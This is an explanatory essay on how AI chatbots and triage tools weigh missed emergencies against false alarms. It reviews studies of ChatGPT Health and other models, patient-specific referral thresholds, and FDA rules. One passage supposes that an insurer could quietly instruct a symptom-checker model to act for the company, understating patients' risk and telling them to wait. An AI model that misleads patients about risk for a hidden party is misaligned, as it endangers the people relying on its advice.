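The pattern reversed when the researchers gave two of the models the exact prompts from the original study, which also required a letter. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only seven of 16 responses for asthma and nine of 16 for diabetic ketoacidosis. Removing the restrictions from the original prompts improved some models' results and worsened others'. The scoring also has a weakness, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the free-text answers and were among the models tested.

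The format can therefore make a model choose the wrong letter when it would have given the right advice in its own words. Nobody has shown that this happened with ChatGPT Health.

A follow-up study by Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, tested three small models on all 60 of the original cases. Anyone can examine the inner workings of these models. Answering freely raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points in the smallest model and lowered it by 10 in a larger version of the same model. It lowered accuracy by 7 points in the third model, but that drop could be due to chance.

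The researchers could also tell from a model's internal activity, as it read a case, whether the patient might need emergency care, and they could do so about equally well in both formats. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose a letter. When the two formats led to different advice, the answers were usually one level of urgency apart. This looks more like a change of threshold than a loss of medical knowledge, although the researchers don't rule out other differences in how the models represented the cases.

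When answering in free text, one of the models sometimes gave conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if blood pressure was above 180/120 and to a clinic the same day if it was somewhat lower. A patient without a blood pressure monitor can't follow that advice.

### How to recover a cost ratio from a model's answers

A model can send too few people to hospital because it underestimates their risk or because it applies too high a threshold. Yamin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using the cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues had written. Their method needs only the model's answers:

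1. Describe a patient and ask for the probability that he needs emergency care, without mentioning costs or asking for a decision. One example is a 58-year-old former smoker who passed red urine once this morning and now feels fine.
2. In a separate conversation, give the same description and ask whether he should go to the emergency department now, yes or no.
3. Repeat both questions for many patients. Yamin and colleagues used 1,248 variants, including the textbook emergencies and some extra mental health cases.
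4. Find the probability at which the model's decisions switch from no to yes, and convert that threshold into a cost ratio with the usual formula.

Suppose a model gives four patients probabilities of 3%, 8%, 15% and 40%, and sends only the last two to hospital. Its threshold is somewhere between 8% and 15%, so its decisions fit a weighting in which a missed case counts about 6 to 12 times as much as an unnecessary referral.

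Real answers are less tidy, because a model may refer one patient at 10% and send another home at 20%. Yamin and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic curve, in which the chance of a "yes" rises smoothly with the stated probability p:

chance of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × p))

The threshold is the point where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, which is p = −a / b. Across models and instructions, referring everyone above the threshold generally reproduced 80% to 100% of the decisions.

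This method compares the model's decisions only with its own probabilities, so it doesn't require knowing which patients really had emergencies. Its main weakness is that those probabilities can be wrong. Suppose a model refers patients when it gives them at least a 20% chance of an emergency, but only 5% of the patients it puts at 20% have one. Its stated probabilities imply a cost ratio of 4, but the actual risk at its threshold is 5%, which corresponds to a ratio of 19. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so the recovered ratios describe the models' answers better than their effects on patients.

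### The models' default ratios

Yamin and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning, meaning how much the model works through a problem before it answers. When nobody stated a priority, the ratios recovered from these 18 configurations ranged from moderately to strongly in favour of avoiding missed emergencies. The ratios varied with both the model and the level of reasoning. A hospital that lowered the reasoning level to get faster answers could therefore change its referral threshold without knowing it.

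The models ranked patients by risk well, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with an emergency a higher probability of having one than a randomly chosen patient without, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But these figures rest on the same two emergency patients. When the researchers added the textbook emergencies and the cases where physicians would also have accepted a visit within 48 hours, the AUROC of the models at high reasoning fell to between 0.88 and 0.94.

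ChatGPT Health sent 48% of the emergencies to hospital, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. With no stated priority, models from the other families shown in the comparison sent 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates from 12% to 28%. Even a model with the worst of those figures, 94% sensitivity and a 28% false-alarm rate, would suit most people better than ChatGPT Health. If 5% of the people who ask a chatbot for advice have an emergency, that model would raise about seven more false alarms than ChatGPT Health for each extra emergency it found. If only 1% do, it would raise about 39 more, still well below the ratio of 99 implied by many Dutch GPs' answers about chest pain.

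The false alarms in this test were also fairly mild. ChatGPT Health raised about 50 among 512 responses, according to counts in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Nearly all were for patients who needed to see a doctor anyway, mostly within two days.

### Telling a model the costs

A developer can also tell the model the cost of each error. In one prompt, Yamin and colleagues assigned a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit, and told the model to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. They tried seven ratios, from 1:100, where an unnecessary visit is 100 times as bad as a missed emergency, to 100:1, where a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. They then inferred a ratio from the model's decisions and compared it with the one they had requested.

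The results depended on the model:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning.
- GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and the DeepSeek models followed them closely when they used reasoning. Without it they barely moved, and kept sending people to hospital even when the prompt put a high cost on unnecessary visits.
- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic, moved in the right direction at every level of reasoning, but not far enough, especially at the extremes. A clinic that asked one of them for a ratio of 100 would get a lower one.

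Giving the model a probability threshold instead of the costs produced similar results.

Because a model's probabilities may be wrong, Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose its threshold by testing different cut-offs on a modest sample of local cases that clinicians have reviewed. The hospital can then apply the threshold to the model's probabilities itself instead of relying on the model to follow a prompt. It would need to choose the threshold again if the model or the hospital's patients changed.

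*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category instead of writing advice. On 10,000 real cases from symptom-assessment software, the best model agreed with the existing algorithm only 56% of the time, so Bontrup doesn't recommend replacing that algorithm. But the models could help to recognise emergencies early. With a 5% error margin, the best one could decide for about half of the users whether they had an emergency, and the rest would carry on answering questions. Each service could choose its own margin, but to reflect a cost ratio it would need a stricter limit on missed emergencies than on false alarms.

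### Was ChatGPT Health's threshold to blame?

Yamin and colleagues argue that much of ChatGPT Health's failure came from how it weighed the two errors rather than from poor medical knowledge. The original study offers some support for this. In 12 scenarios, physicians accepted either a doctor's visit within 48 hours or the emergency department, and the tool recommended the less urgent option 73% of the time. This result is better evidence of a high threshold than the two emergency patients because it covers more conditions.

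But a high threshold can't explain all the missed emergencies. According to the original study's log, ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini, and its published decisions resembled that model's more than any other's. If the threshold were the only problem, the tool's results would fall on GPT-5-mini's curve, which shows the share of emergencies the model's probabilities can identify at each false-alarm rate. The tool found a smaller share than the curve shows at the same false-alarm rate, though the gap was much smaller on the larger set of cases.

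In the most striking result in favour of steering, GPT-5-mini sent roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital, with no increase in false alarms, when told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Lowering the threshold alone would normally have increased false alarms too, so this result also suggests that the original decisions were inconsistent as well as too reluctant to send people to hospital.

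ChatGPT Health showed other signs of inconsistency. Where physicians accepted two answers, it changed its advice in 13% of responses with a comment from friends or family playing down the symptoms, compared with 3% without one. The tool has a banner that directs people to a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no test results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. Normal blood tests don't make someone with suicidal thoughts safe, so no reasonable cost ratio would produce that difference.

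The two studies also allowed different answers. ChatGPT Health could recommend seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, while the models that Yamin and colleagues tested could answer only yes or no to emergency care. A model that would choose the middle option for the asthma patient might well answer yes if the only alternative were no. This difference could therefore explain some of the gap between 48% and 94%.

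The tool's explanations don't settle the matter either. In the asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but then treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It may have judged an emergency unlikely, which would be a medical mistake, or it may have recognised a substantial risk and still advised waiting. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked for a confidence score, but that measured how sure the tool was of its letter, not how likely an emergency was. The score also gave almost no warning of errors, averaging 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones.

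Asking ChatGPT Health separately for the probability of an emergency and for a decision could reveal the threshold it applies, but the version in the study is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its exact configuration. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the product, but they showed that a stated cost ratio can change the advice of models like the one it used. The threshold is therefore a plausible cause of many of the product's misses, though the 48% comes from only two patients, too few to estimate how many.

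### Newer models, answering in their own words

A later study avoids the multiple-choice problem and includes many more emergencies. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). Fifty of the questions described someone who needed emergency care immediately. The chatbots answered in ordinary language, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

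| Chatbot | Emergencies given advice that wasn't urgent enough (of 50) | Questions with clinically consistent answers on two occasions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 (8%) | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 (16%) | 89% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11 (22%) | 85% |

These rates are far below 52%, but the questions and the products were different, so the comparison can't measure how much ChatGPT Health has improved. The rates do show that chatbots still miss emergencies when they can answer freely. The differences between the three may reflect their thresholds or their medical skill, and separating the two would require each model's probabilities as well as its advice.

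A model's default may be hard to rely on because its answers can change. When Grok was asked the same questions in early and mid-July, about one in seven of its answers changed in a clinically important way. The companies may have updated their products in between, and a patient would have no way of knowing.

### Three sets of costs for Nigerian clinics

If each model has its own default weights, choosing a model also means choosing a cost ratio. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) shows this with 200 invented patients with fever, based on records from 19 primary health centres in Nigeria. Gabriel and Olawuyi both work for Iyawo Health, which runs an AI system in such clinics. Each model had to decide whether to treat each patient at the clinic, refer them the same day or refer them immediately.

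With three possible decisions there are six possible errors, and each needs its own cost. Gabriel and Olawuyi's "balanced" costs are as follows.

| What the patient needs | Model says treat here | Model says refer today | Model says refer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment at the clinic | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Referral today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Referral now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

These costs imply several thresholds. If a patient certainly needs a referral, the only choice is whether to refer them now or later today. Waiting costs 8 if the patient needed to go now, and rushing costs 2 if they didn't. The ratio is therefore 4 to 1, and the threshold for referring now is a 20% chance that the patient needs it.

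Gabriel and Olawuyi also tried two other sets of costs. One raises the cost of treating an emergency at the clinic to 50 and sets a low cost for unnecessary referrals, as might be the case where hospitals have room. The other raises the cost of rushing a treatable patient to hospital to 8, for places where hospitals are nearly full. The next table gives their reported average cost per patient.

| Costs | Lowest | Next lowest |
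|---|---|---|
| Emergencies come first | Refer everyone now (0.70) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.91) |
| Hospitals nearly full | Llama 3.1 8B (1.31) | Refer everyone today (1.33) |
| Balanced | Llama 3.3 70B (1.86) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1.91) |

The results for the balanced set of costs don't match the paper's cost table. Under that table, referring everyone immediately would have a cost of 1.20, which is lower than the reported figure for either model. Recalculating from the published counts gives about 0.7 to 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.9 to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Claude should come first. The other two sets of costs still have different winners.

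Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranks first when hospitals are nearly full, which is worrying because it told 77 of the 100 emergency patients to go today when they needed to go now. That delay could be fatal for someone with meningitis, and a clinic that chose the model to protect a crowded hospital would be accepting it. The model still scored 100% on a simpler safety measure that counts any referral as a success, because it never told an emergency patient to stay at the clinic.

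Half of the invented patients are emergencies, far more than a clinic would normally see, which makes referring everyone look better than it would be in practice. Gabriel and Olawuyi call their costs illustrative and say each health system would need its own. They gave every model the same prompt, which stated no costs. A clinic with a capable model might do better to tell it the costs than to look for a model whose defaults fit.

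### Asking the same model to act for someone else

A model's default weights come partly from the people who trained it. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers first train a model on a large body of text, then adjust it using examples and rankings from paid workers. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had only about 40 of these workers. Their preferences for cautious or reassuring answers could have affected a referral threshold, even though they were not choosing one.

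An instruction can then move the model away from that default without mentioning costs. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who was short for his age for no known medical reason, and whose family wanted growth hormone. His doctor might think two years of daily injections were not worth the risk of rare side effects, while the boy might want them even for an extra two centimetres. The researchers asked GPT-4 to respond as the doctor, as the insurance company and as the parents, to show that the same model can take on each party's values.

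This demonstration covers a single treatment decision, so it doesn't show how far a role would move a triage threshold. A role is also a much vaguer instruction than a cost ratio. A model acting for an insurer might give more weight to the price of a hospital visit, or it might state a lower risk than it otherwise would, which would mislead the patient. Researchers could check by asking the model for the probability of an emergency under each role. If the advice changes but the probability doesn't, the role has affected only the weights.

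Patients can't run that check on a chatbot whose instructions they never see. An insurer offering its members a symptom checker could add one sentence telling the model to act on the company's behalf, and a member told to wait would see only the advice.

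## Should each patient's own values set the threshold?

Joan and Ruth each have a mole with a 2% chance of being cancer. Joan thinks a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so she wants a referral if her risk is above 1%. Ruth dreads hospitals and thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad, so she wants a referral only if her risk is above 5%. A tool with a 3% threshold sends them both home, though Joan wants a referral. Lowering the threshold to 1% would refer them both, including Ruth, who doesn't want it. Several philosophers therefore think the threshold should depend on the patient, while others worry about how that would affect everyone else in the queue.

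### Why evidence alone can't decide

The argument for using patients' values starts from Rudner's (1953) point, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

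One reply is that scientists, or software, should report the probability and let someone else decide. Rudner answers that anyone who reports a probability of 2% has already accepted the hypothesis that 2% is the right figure. That is true, but it matters less for a triage tool, because Joan can apply her own threshold if the tool reports "2%" rather than "benign".

Rudner's critics mostly don't dispute the medical case. Bruce Wavell, in the journal *Zygon*, objects that the argument covers only applied science, but he accepts it for social and medical purposes. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's argument was flawed but defends its conclusion differently, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions.

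In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) finds the same problem at earlier stages of research. Scientists also risk error when they choose a method, classify data and interpret results, and the people who later use the research may never hear about those choices. For example, developers of a skin cancer tool must decide whether a borderline mole counts as cancer in the training data, and their decision affects the probabilities the tool reports. Douglas concludes that scientists themselves should weigh the foreseeable consequences of their errors.

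The argument from inductive risk shows only that the threshold has to depend on somebody's values. Those values could be the patient's, the manufacturer's or the health service's, so choosing the patient's requires a further argument.

### Six ways to use a tool's output

Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and two colleagues argued in a 2022 commentary, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), that patients weigh the two errors differently, so a programmer who builds in one threshold ignores the values of all patients who would have chosen another. This undermines patients' autonomy, their right to make decisions about their own lives. Birch and his colleagues therefore say that software should either show the probability or adapt its recommendation to the patient's "risk-value profile", a record of how she feels about each kind of error and its consequences.

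It compares six pathways, using breast screening as the example.

| Pathway | What the software produces | How the patient's values count | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A probability of cancer | The clinician takes them into account | Clinician |
| B | A recommendation | They set the software's threshold | Clinician |
| C | A probability of cancer | They don't | Clinician |
| D | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | They don't | Clinician |
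| E | A decision from a fixed threshold | They don't | Software |
| F | A decision | They set the software's threshold | Software |

The commentary favours A and B, and calls for more research on how to make them work. C and D keep a clinician but ignore the patient's values, which could erode her trust. F respects her values but leaves out the clinician, and Stanford HAI reports that patient groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected leaving the clinician out. E ignores her values and leaves out the clinician. NHS skin clinics that let DERM discharge patients by itself use E, and clinics that add a second read use something close to D.

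The objection to F depends on what patients would accept in 2022, so it could weaken as people get used to medical AI. The objection to C, D and E doesn't depend on opinion in the same way.

Stanford HAI suggests that a patient who wants to avoid treatment might have a threshold of 90% or more. By the usual formula, that would make one false alarm at least as bad as nine missed cancers. Ruth dislikes hospitals, but she doesn't think a false alarm is nearly that bad. Anyone who lets patients choose a threshold should show them how bad each setting makes a false alarm compared with a missed cancer.

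### Can a questionnaire measure a patient's values?

The commentary proposes a short questionnaire, modelled on the ones financial advisers use to gauge how much risk an investor will take. One question is whether the patient would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than miss a cancerous one. Joan would presumably say yes, but that wouldn't show whether her threshold was 3% or 0.3%.

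Yu and colleagues describe a more exact method, the "standard gamble", in which a person chooses between living with a health problem for certain and a gamble that leads either to normal health or to death. The interviewer changes the odds until the person has no preference. Suppose a patient would accept a 1 in 100 risk of death to avoid having a cancer found late, and a 1 in 10,000 risk to avoid a false alarm. Her cost ratio is 100 and her threshold is about 1%. If she had said 1 in 5,000 for the false alarm, her ratio would be 50 and her threshold about 2%. Few people have a firm sense of the difference between a 1 in 10,000 risk and a 1 in 5,000 risk, but it would decide whether someone with a 1.5% risk of cancer saw a dermatologist.

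Yu and colleagues warn that these interviews take a long time and that the answers depend on how the interviewer frames the question. Many patients also don't know about overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have harmed them. Birch, Creel and their colleagues accept these problems. They want researchers to test the questionnaire and explain the concepts to patients, and they would let a patient depart from her usual profile on a particular occasion. These measures should help patients who misunderstood the question, but not those who have no settled view. A common threshold based on surveys has the same weakness, because it averages the same unstable answers.

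Asking patients about their values takes time, which an emergency department may not have. A clinic can send a questionnaire weeks before a mammogram, but a patient can't fill one in during a stroke. The family may have to speak for the patient, and they may be wrong about what the patient values.

Two philosophers disagree about how far to rely on families. In *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty*, Birch (2023) discusses people who seem unresponsive after a brain injury. In one study, researchers used machine learning to look for brain activity in response to spoken commands, and found it in 16 of 104 patients. At their statistical cut-off, about five of the 104 would have seemed to respond by chance even if none had. The family may withdraw life support from someone who is conscious if doctors miss a response, or continue treatment in false hope if doctors report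 one that isn't there.

Birch proposes giving the family a probability for their relative, calculated from starting assumptions that partly reflect the patient's attitude to the two errors. Wandrey, in *Patient values and inductive risk in disorders of consciousness*, replies that families may misjudge what the patient would want, and that this method adds to their burden because their answers would affect whether doctors detect a response. She would keep the patient's values out of the evidence and use them to decide how to act on it.

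Wandrey's approach also makes more sense for triage. Joan's fear of cancer doesn't make her mole more dangerous, so the tool should report the same 2% for her and for Ruth. If the tool raised Joan's figure because she was afraid and then compared it with her low threshold, it would count her fear twice.

The 2% may itself be doubtful. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, and tested them on the same 100 patients. The models used different statistical methods and ways of measuring the tumours, and were trained on patients from different hospitals. Although each was trained on 10,000 patients, the estimates for a single patient typically covered a range of 39 percentage points. At a threshold of 10%, an average of 11% of the models would have led to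 a different decision from the majority. When the models differed only in the sample of patients used to train them, the figure was 1%. The usual tests would not have revealed this disagreement, because the models were about equally good at ranking patients by risk.

The range would probably be narrower at a skin clinic, because estimates vary less for rarer conditions and malignancy is less common there than among the ovarian tumours, 37% of which were malignant. The commentary suggests reporting a range if the training data are poor. A range of 2% to 4% would still give Joan and Ruth clear answers, though not someone with a threshold of 3%. A fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because the tool would report the same doubtful estimate as "benign" and the patient would never learn that it was doubtful.

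Birch, Creel and their colleagues concede that the software still needs a sensible default threshold for patients who have no preference or don't want to state one. This is a large concession, because someone other than the patient has to choose the default, and it could end up applying to most people, including those who are too ill to answer or who skip the form.

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports that people have generally not based thresholds on how good or bad each outcome is for the patient. It also calls it curious that a threshold may take no account of age or other illnesses, although both can change the harm an error does. Some American advice on bowel screening does imply a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75. Without requiring anyone to fill in a form, a default for skin cancer could similarly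 set a higher threshold for a frail patient whom a slow-growing tumour may never harm.

### Value-flexible AI and its critics

The idea of adapting medical software to each patient's values came up a few years earlier in a debate about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by disease-free survival, or how long patients live without the cancer. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objects that some patients would rather have a shorter life with less treatment. They can tell the doctor so after seeing the list, but by then they are reacting to a ranking based on someone else's priorities. McDougall wants "value-flexible" AI, in which the patient's values determine the ranking from the start.

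She also fears that doctors and patients will think the computer has found the right answer and won't notice that its ranking depends on a value judgement. A triage tool makes this more likely because a patient whose mole is labelled "benign" has nothing to compare the label with, whereas Watson at least listed other treatments.

Di Nucci (2019), in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that Watson only gives advice and that the doctor and patient still make the decision. He expects machine learning to account for individual preferences better than an overworked oncologist would. But he worries that including the patient's values would make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, answers that she sees opportunities as well as risks in these systems.

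Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decisions is a good defence of a tool that shows a doctor a probability. That defence doesn't apply when DERM discharges a patient before a dermatologist has seen her, because nobody is left to take the advice.

The opacity he worries about is a serious problem for pathway B. If the software recommended a referral for Joan and not for Ruth, a dermatologist who saw that their moles were equally suspicious might think it had made a mistake. Pathway A keeps the risk and the threshold separate anyway, and the software in pathway B could avoid the problem by displaying them separately, as "risk 2%, patient's threshold 1%".

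Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) come closer to McDougall's view in a later chapter, *Ethics of medical AI*. They point out that when IBM chose disease-free survival as Watson's goal, it made a contested choice the new default. A manufacturer does the same when it chooses a referral threshold.

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, propose testing whether software respects patients' values by measuring "value-congruence", or how well a choice fits what the patient cares about. The measure comes from research on decision aids, which help patients choose between treatments. A skin clinic could ask a sample of patients for their cost ratios and count how many got the decision their ratio implied. At a threshold of 3%, Ruth would count as a success and Joan as a failure.

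A chatbot can tell a patient that it has considered her values and still give her almost the same advice as everyone else. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), researchers told language models from four families what a patient valued. The models acknowledged those values every time but changed their recommendations only modestly, some more than others.

### The case for one threshold

A shared threshold treats patients with the same risk in the same way. Under individual thresholds, Joan could get an appointment while Ruth, with the same risk, did not. If both turned out to have melanoma, the hospital would have to tell Ruth's family that her answers on a form were the reason she wasn't referred. Supporters of individual thresholds can reply that equality means giving each patient's values the same weight, not giving everyone the same appointment. That is a good reply if Ruth understood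 the question and meant her answer, but not if she ticked the wrong box in a hurry.

Individual thresholds could also favour confident patients. Imagine 200 people with a 2% risk who all care equally about missed cancers. Half of them say so forcefully and get a referral, while the other half don't like to make a fuss, so they go home without one. About two in each group have cancer, but doctors find it only in the confident ones. A questionnaire that reached everyone might reduce this problem. It might even lead to more referrals for poorer and less educated patients, who were less willing than others to accept missed cancers in Boone's bowel screening study.

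Patients might also exaggerate their fear of cancer. This is the main weakness of the comparison with financial advice, because an investor who overstates her tolerance for risk risks her own money, while a patient who exaggerates takes an appointment from someone else. Once people learned which answers led to a referral, the questionnaire would also stop measuring what they really wanted.

A threshold could instead reflect a community's values. Harvard Magazine describes Isaac Kohane's Human Values Project, which tests language models in settings as different as the Indian countryside and American cities to find out how well the models match local decisions and whether researchers can adjust them. Using local values could prevent one country's priorities from becoming the default everywhere. But a local average would still be wrong for at least one of Joan and Ruth, even if they lived on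 the same street.

### The clinician as the patient's agent

In pathway A, the clinician turns the probability into a recommendation on the patient's behalf. A conversation can reveal things a questionnaire would miss. If Joan is afraid because her sister died of melanoma, her family history explains her low threshold, but it is also a reason to think her risk is above 2%. A doctor can also notice that Ruth is refusing a biopsy because she thinks it means major surgery. Yu and colleagues think thoughtful clinicians are indispensable because they understand a patient's values in this way, and Barreñada and colleagues agree that AI should inform decisions, not dictate them.

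Clinicians are imperfect agents for their patients, though. GPs' thresholds vary widely, and doctors often guess wrongly what their patients want. Birch, Creel and their colleagues admit that some clinicians may be unwilling or unprepared to use a risk-value profile. A hospital doctor has to act for the other people on the list as well as for Joan. Telling patients their risk gives them some protection, because if Joan hears "2%", she can ask why that isn't enough for a referral.

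Pathways A and B also need a clinician to read every image, which would use up much of the time that hospitals buy triage tools to save. A quicker version would consult the patient only when her preference could change the result. If hardly anyone has a threshold below 0.5% or above 10%, the clinic needs to talk only to people whose risk lies between those figures.

### Joan and Ruth at the clinic

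When the clinic has plenty of appointments, it can satisfy both women without a questionnaire. It sets the threshold at 1%, offers each of them an appointment and tells them their risk. Joan accepts and Ruth declines. But Ruth now knows about a risk she might have preferred not to hear about.

If the threshold is 3%, Ruth is content but Joan can do nothing about it, because a patient can decline an appointment but can't give herself one. Individual thresholds therefore matter most for people who want more care than the default provides.

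A right to decline a referral is much stronger than a claim to receive one. Ruth's refusal only requires others to leave her alone, so she doesn't have to justify it. An infectious disease such as tuberculosis is different, because a patient who refuses a test may infect other people. Joan is asking for a dermatologist's time and for someone to pay for it. If an appointment is available, her wish to have it is a good reason to see her, unless her risk is so low that the tests would probably do her more harm than good on any sensible weighting.

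Now suppose the clinic has only one appointment left, and a third patient, Mary, has a 6% risk and a cost ratio of 32. One could try to rank the women by how much each would gain from a referral, using her own ratio and counting one false alarm as 1:

- Joan: 0.02 × 99 − 0.98 = 1.00
- Mary: 0.06 × 32 − 0.94 = 0.98
- Ruth: 0.02 × 19 − 0.98 = −0.60

Joan's gain is slightly higher than Mary's, although Mary is three times as likely to have cancer. But the comparison is unsound because each woman's gain is measured in units of how much she minds a false alarm. Joan's ratio could be high because she is terrified of cancer, or because a biopsy hardly bothers her. If a biopsy hardly bothers her and she values finding a cancer as much as Mary does, her gain is only 0.32 on Mary's scale. Her ratio is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which woman would benefit more. Yu and colleagues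 describe the values of competing parties as fundamentally incompatible.

The clinic can therefore use a patient's cost ratio to find out whether she wants an appointment, but not to move her ahead of someone at higher risk. Mary should get the last appointment. Ruth doesn't want it, and Joan should stay on the waiting list until there is one that nobody at higher risk needs.

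## What do regulators and guideline bodies require?

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom mostly require a manufacturer to show how well its triage tool works at the threshold it has chosen, and leave open whose costs that threshold should reflect. A regulator could end the disagreement between Joan, Ruth and the clinic by fixing a cost ratio for every tool, but none of these regulators does. NICE's guideline on cancer referrals in England does give a number, but it is for GPs, not software.

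### American rules for software that reorders scans

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a class for software that triages medical images. For example, if such a tool finds signs of bleeding on a brain scan, it alerts a clinician so that the scan is read sooner. Under the class regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, the tool can't remove any scan from the queue, and ordinary care "remains the default option for all cases". If the tool misses a case, the scan therefore waits its usual turn. A tool like DERM, which can send patients home by itself, would not fit this class.

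The manufacturer has to show that the tool provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time before a clinician reviews an urgent scan. It must also publish the tool's accuracy, with margins of error, and test it on enough patients from important groups to estimate performance in each. The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity, and it doesn't specify who should choose the threshold or whether it should be low or high. The manufacturer has to test whichever threshold it chooses.

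The FDA reviews these tools through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This process may preserve an earlier company's choice of threshold, because a tool that missed many more cases than its predecessor would be hard to call equivalent.

In October 2025, a petition asked FDA to let some radiology tools, including triage software, skip its review before sale. FDA refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The agency still checks how often these tools are wrong before hospitals can buy them, but it doesn't set the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

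### When can a referral tool avoid FDA review?

Some software that advises clinicians doesn't legally count as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from January, explains the four conditions it has to meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
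- It supports a clinician's judgement without directing it.
- It lets the clinician check the basis for each recommendation.

Software that gives a single recommendation normally fails the third condition, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The table shows how FDA would treat several kinds of triage tool.

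| What the tool does | How FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Recommends either conservative care or a spine surgeon for chronic back pain, for a clinician to review | Doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| Does the same for acute back pain after an injury | Device |
| Indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major stroke centre | Device |
| Identifies from an image whether a skin lesion is malignant | Device |
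| Gives recommendations directly to patients | Device, though other FDA policies may exempt it from enforcement |

The chronic back pain tool makes a referral decision, and its developer can sell it without FDA checking how many patients it wrongly keeps from a surgeon. FDA expects the clinician to do the checking instead. It recommends that developers describe the tool's inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of any studies. The list doesn't include how the developer weighed missed cases against false alarms. A clinician could therefore understand why the tool rated surgery as unlikely to help a patient without knowing how likely a benefit must be for the tool to recommend referral.

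FDA treats time-critical tools more strictly because a clinician in a hurry can't check the software's reasoning and is more likely to over-rely on it. But the agency has not defined "time-critical", as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In FDA's examples, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is a device, while software that predicts one over a longer period may escape enforcement. The status of a tool that helps a GP decide on an urgent cancer referral is unclear, since a delay of a few days rarely matters but a delay of a few months can.

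The guidance gives developers of symptom checkers and health chatbots even less help. The FDA confirms that software making recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, and refers developers to its older policies. It sets no limit on how many emergencies such a tool may miss.

### Patients' preferences are optional evidence

In its 2016 guidance on patient preference information, FDA invites companies to submit studies of how patients weigh a device's benefits against its risks. A company could use a survey like Boone's to argue that patients would accept many false alarms for each extra cancer found, and FDA could consider that when judging whether the device's benefits outweigh its risks.

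Such evidence has affected at least one approval. In 2015, FDA approved an obesity implant that blocks nerve signals between the brain and the stomach, after considering a survey it had sponsored. Some patients in the survey would accept the risks of such a device for the weight they could expect to lose.

But companies don't have to submit these studies. The 2016 guidance covers the approval routes for new kinds of device and for high-risk ones, while most image triage tools use the 510(k) process. A company would also have little reason to submit a survey showing that patients wanted a lower threshold if hospitals preferred a tool with fewer false alarms.

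### The EU's AI Act and its new dates

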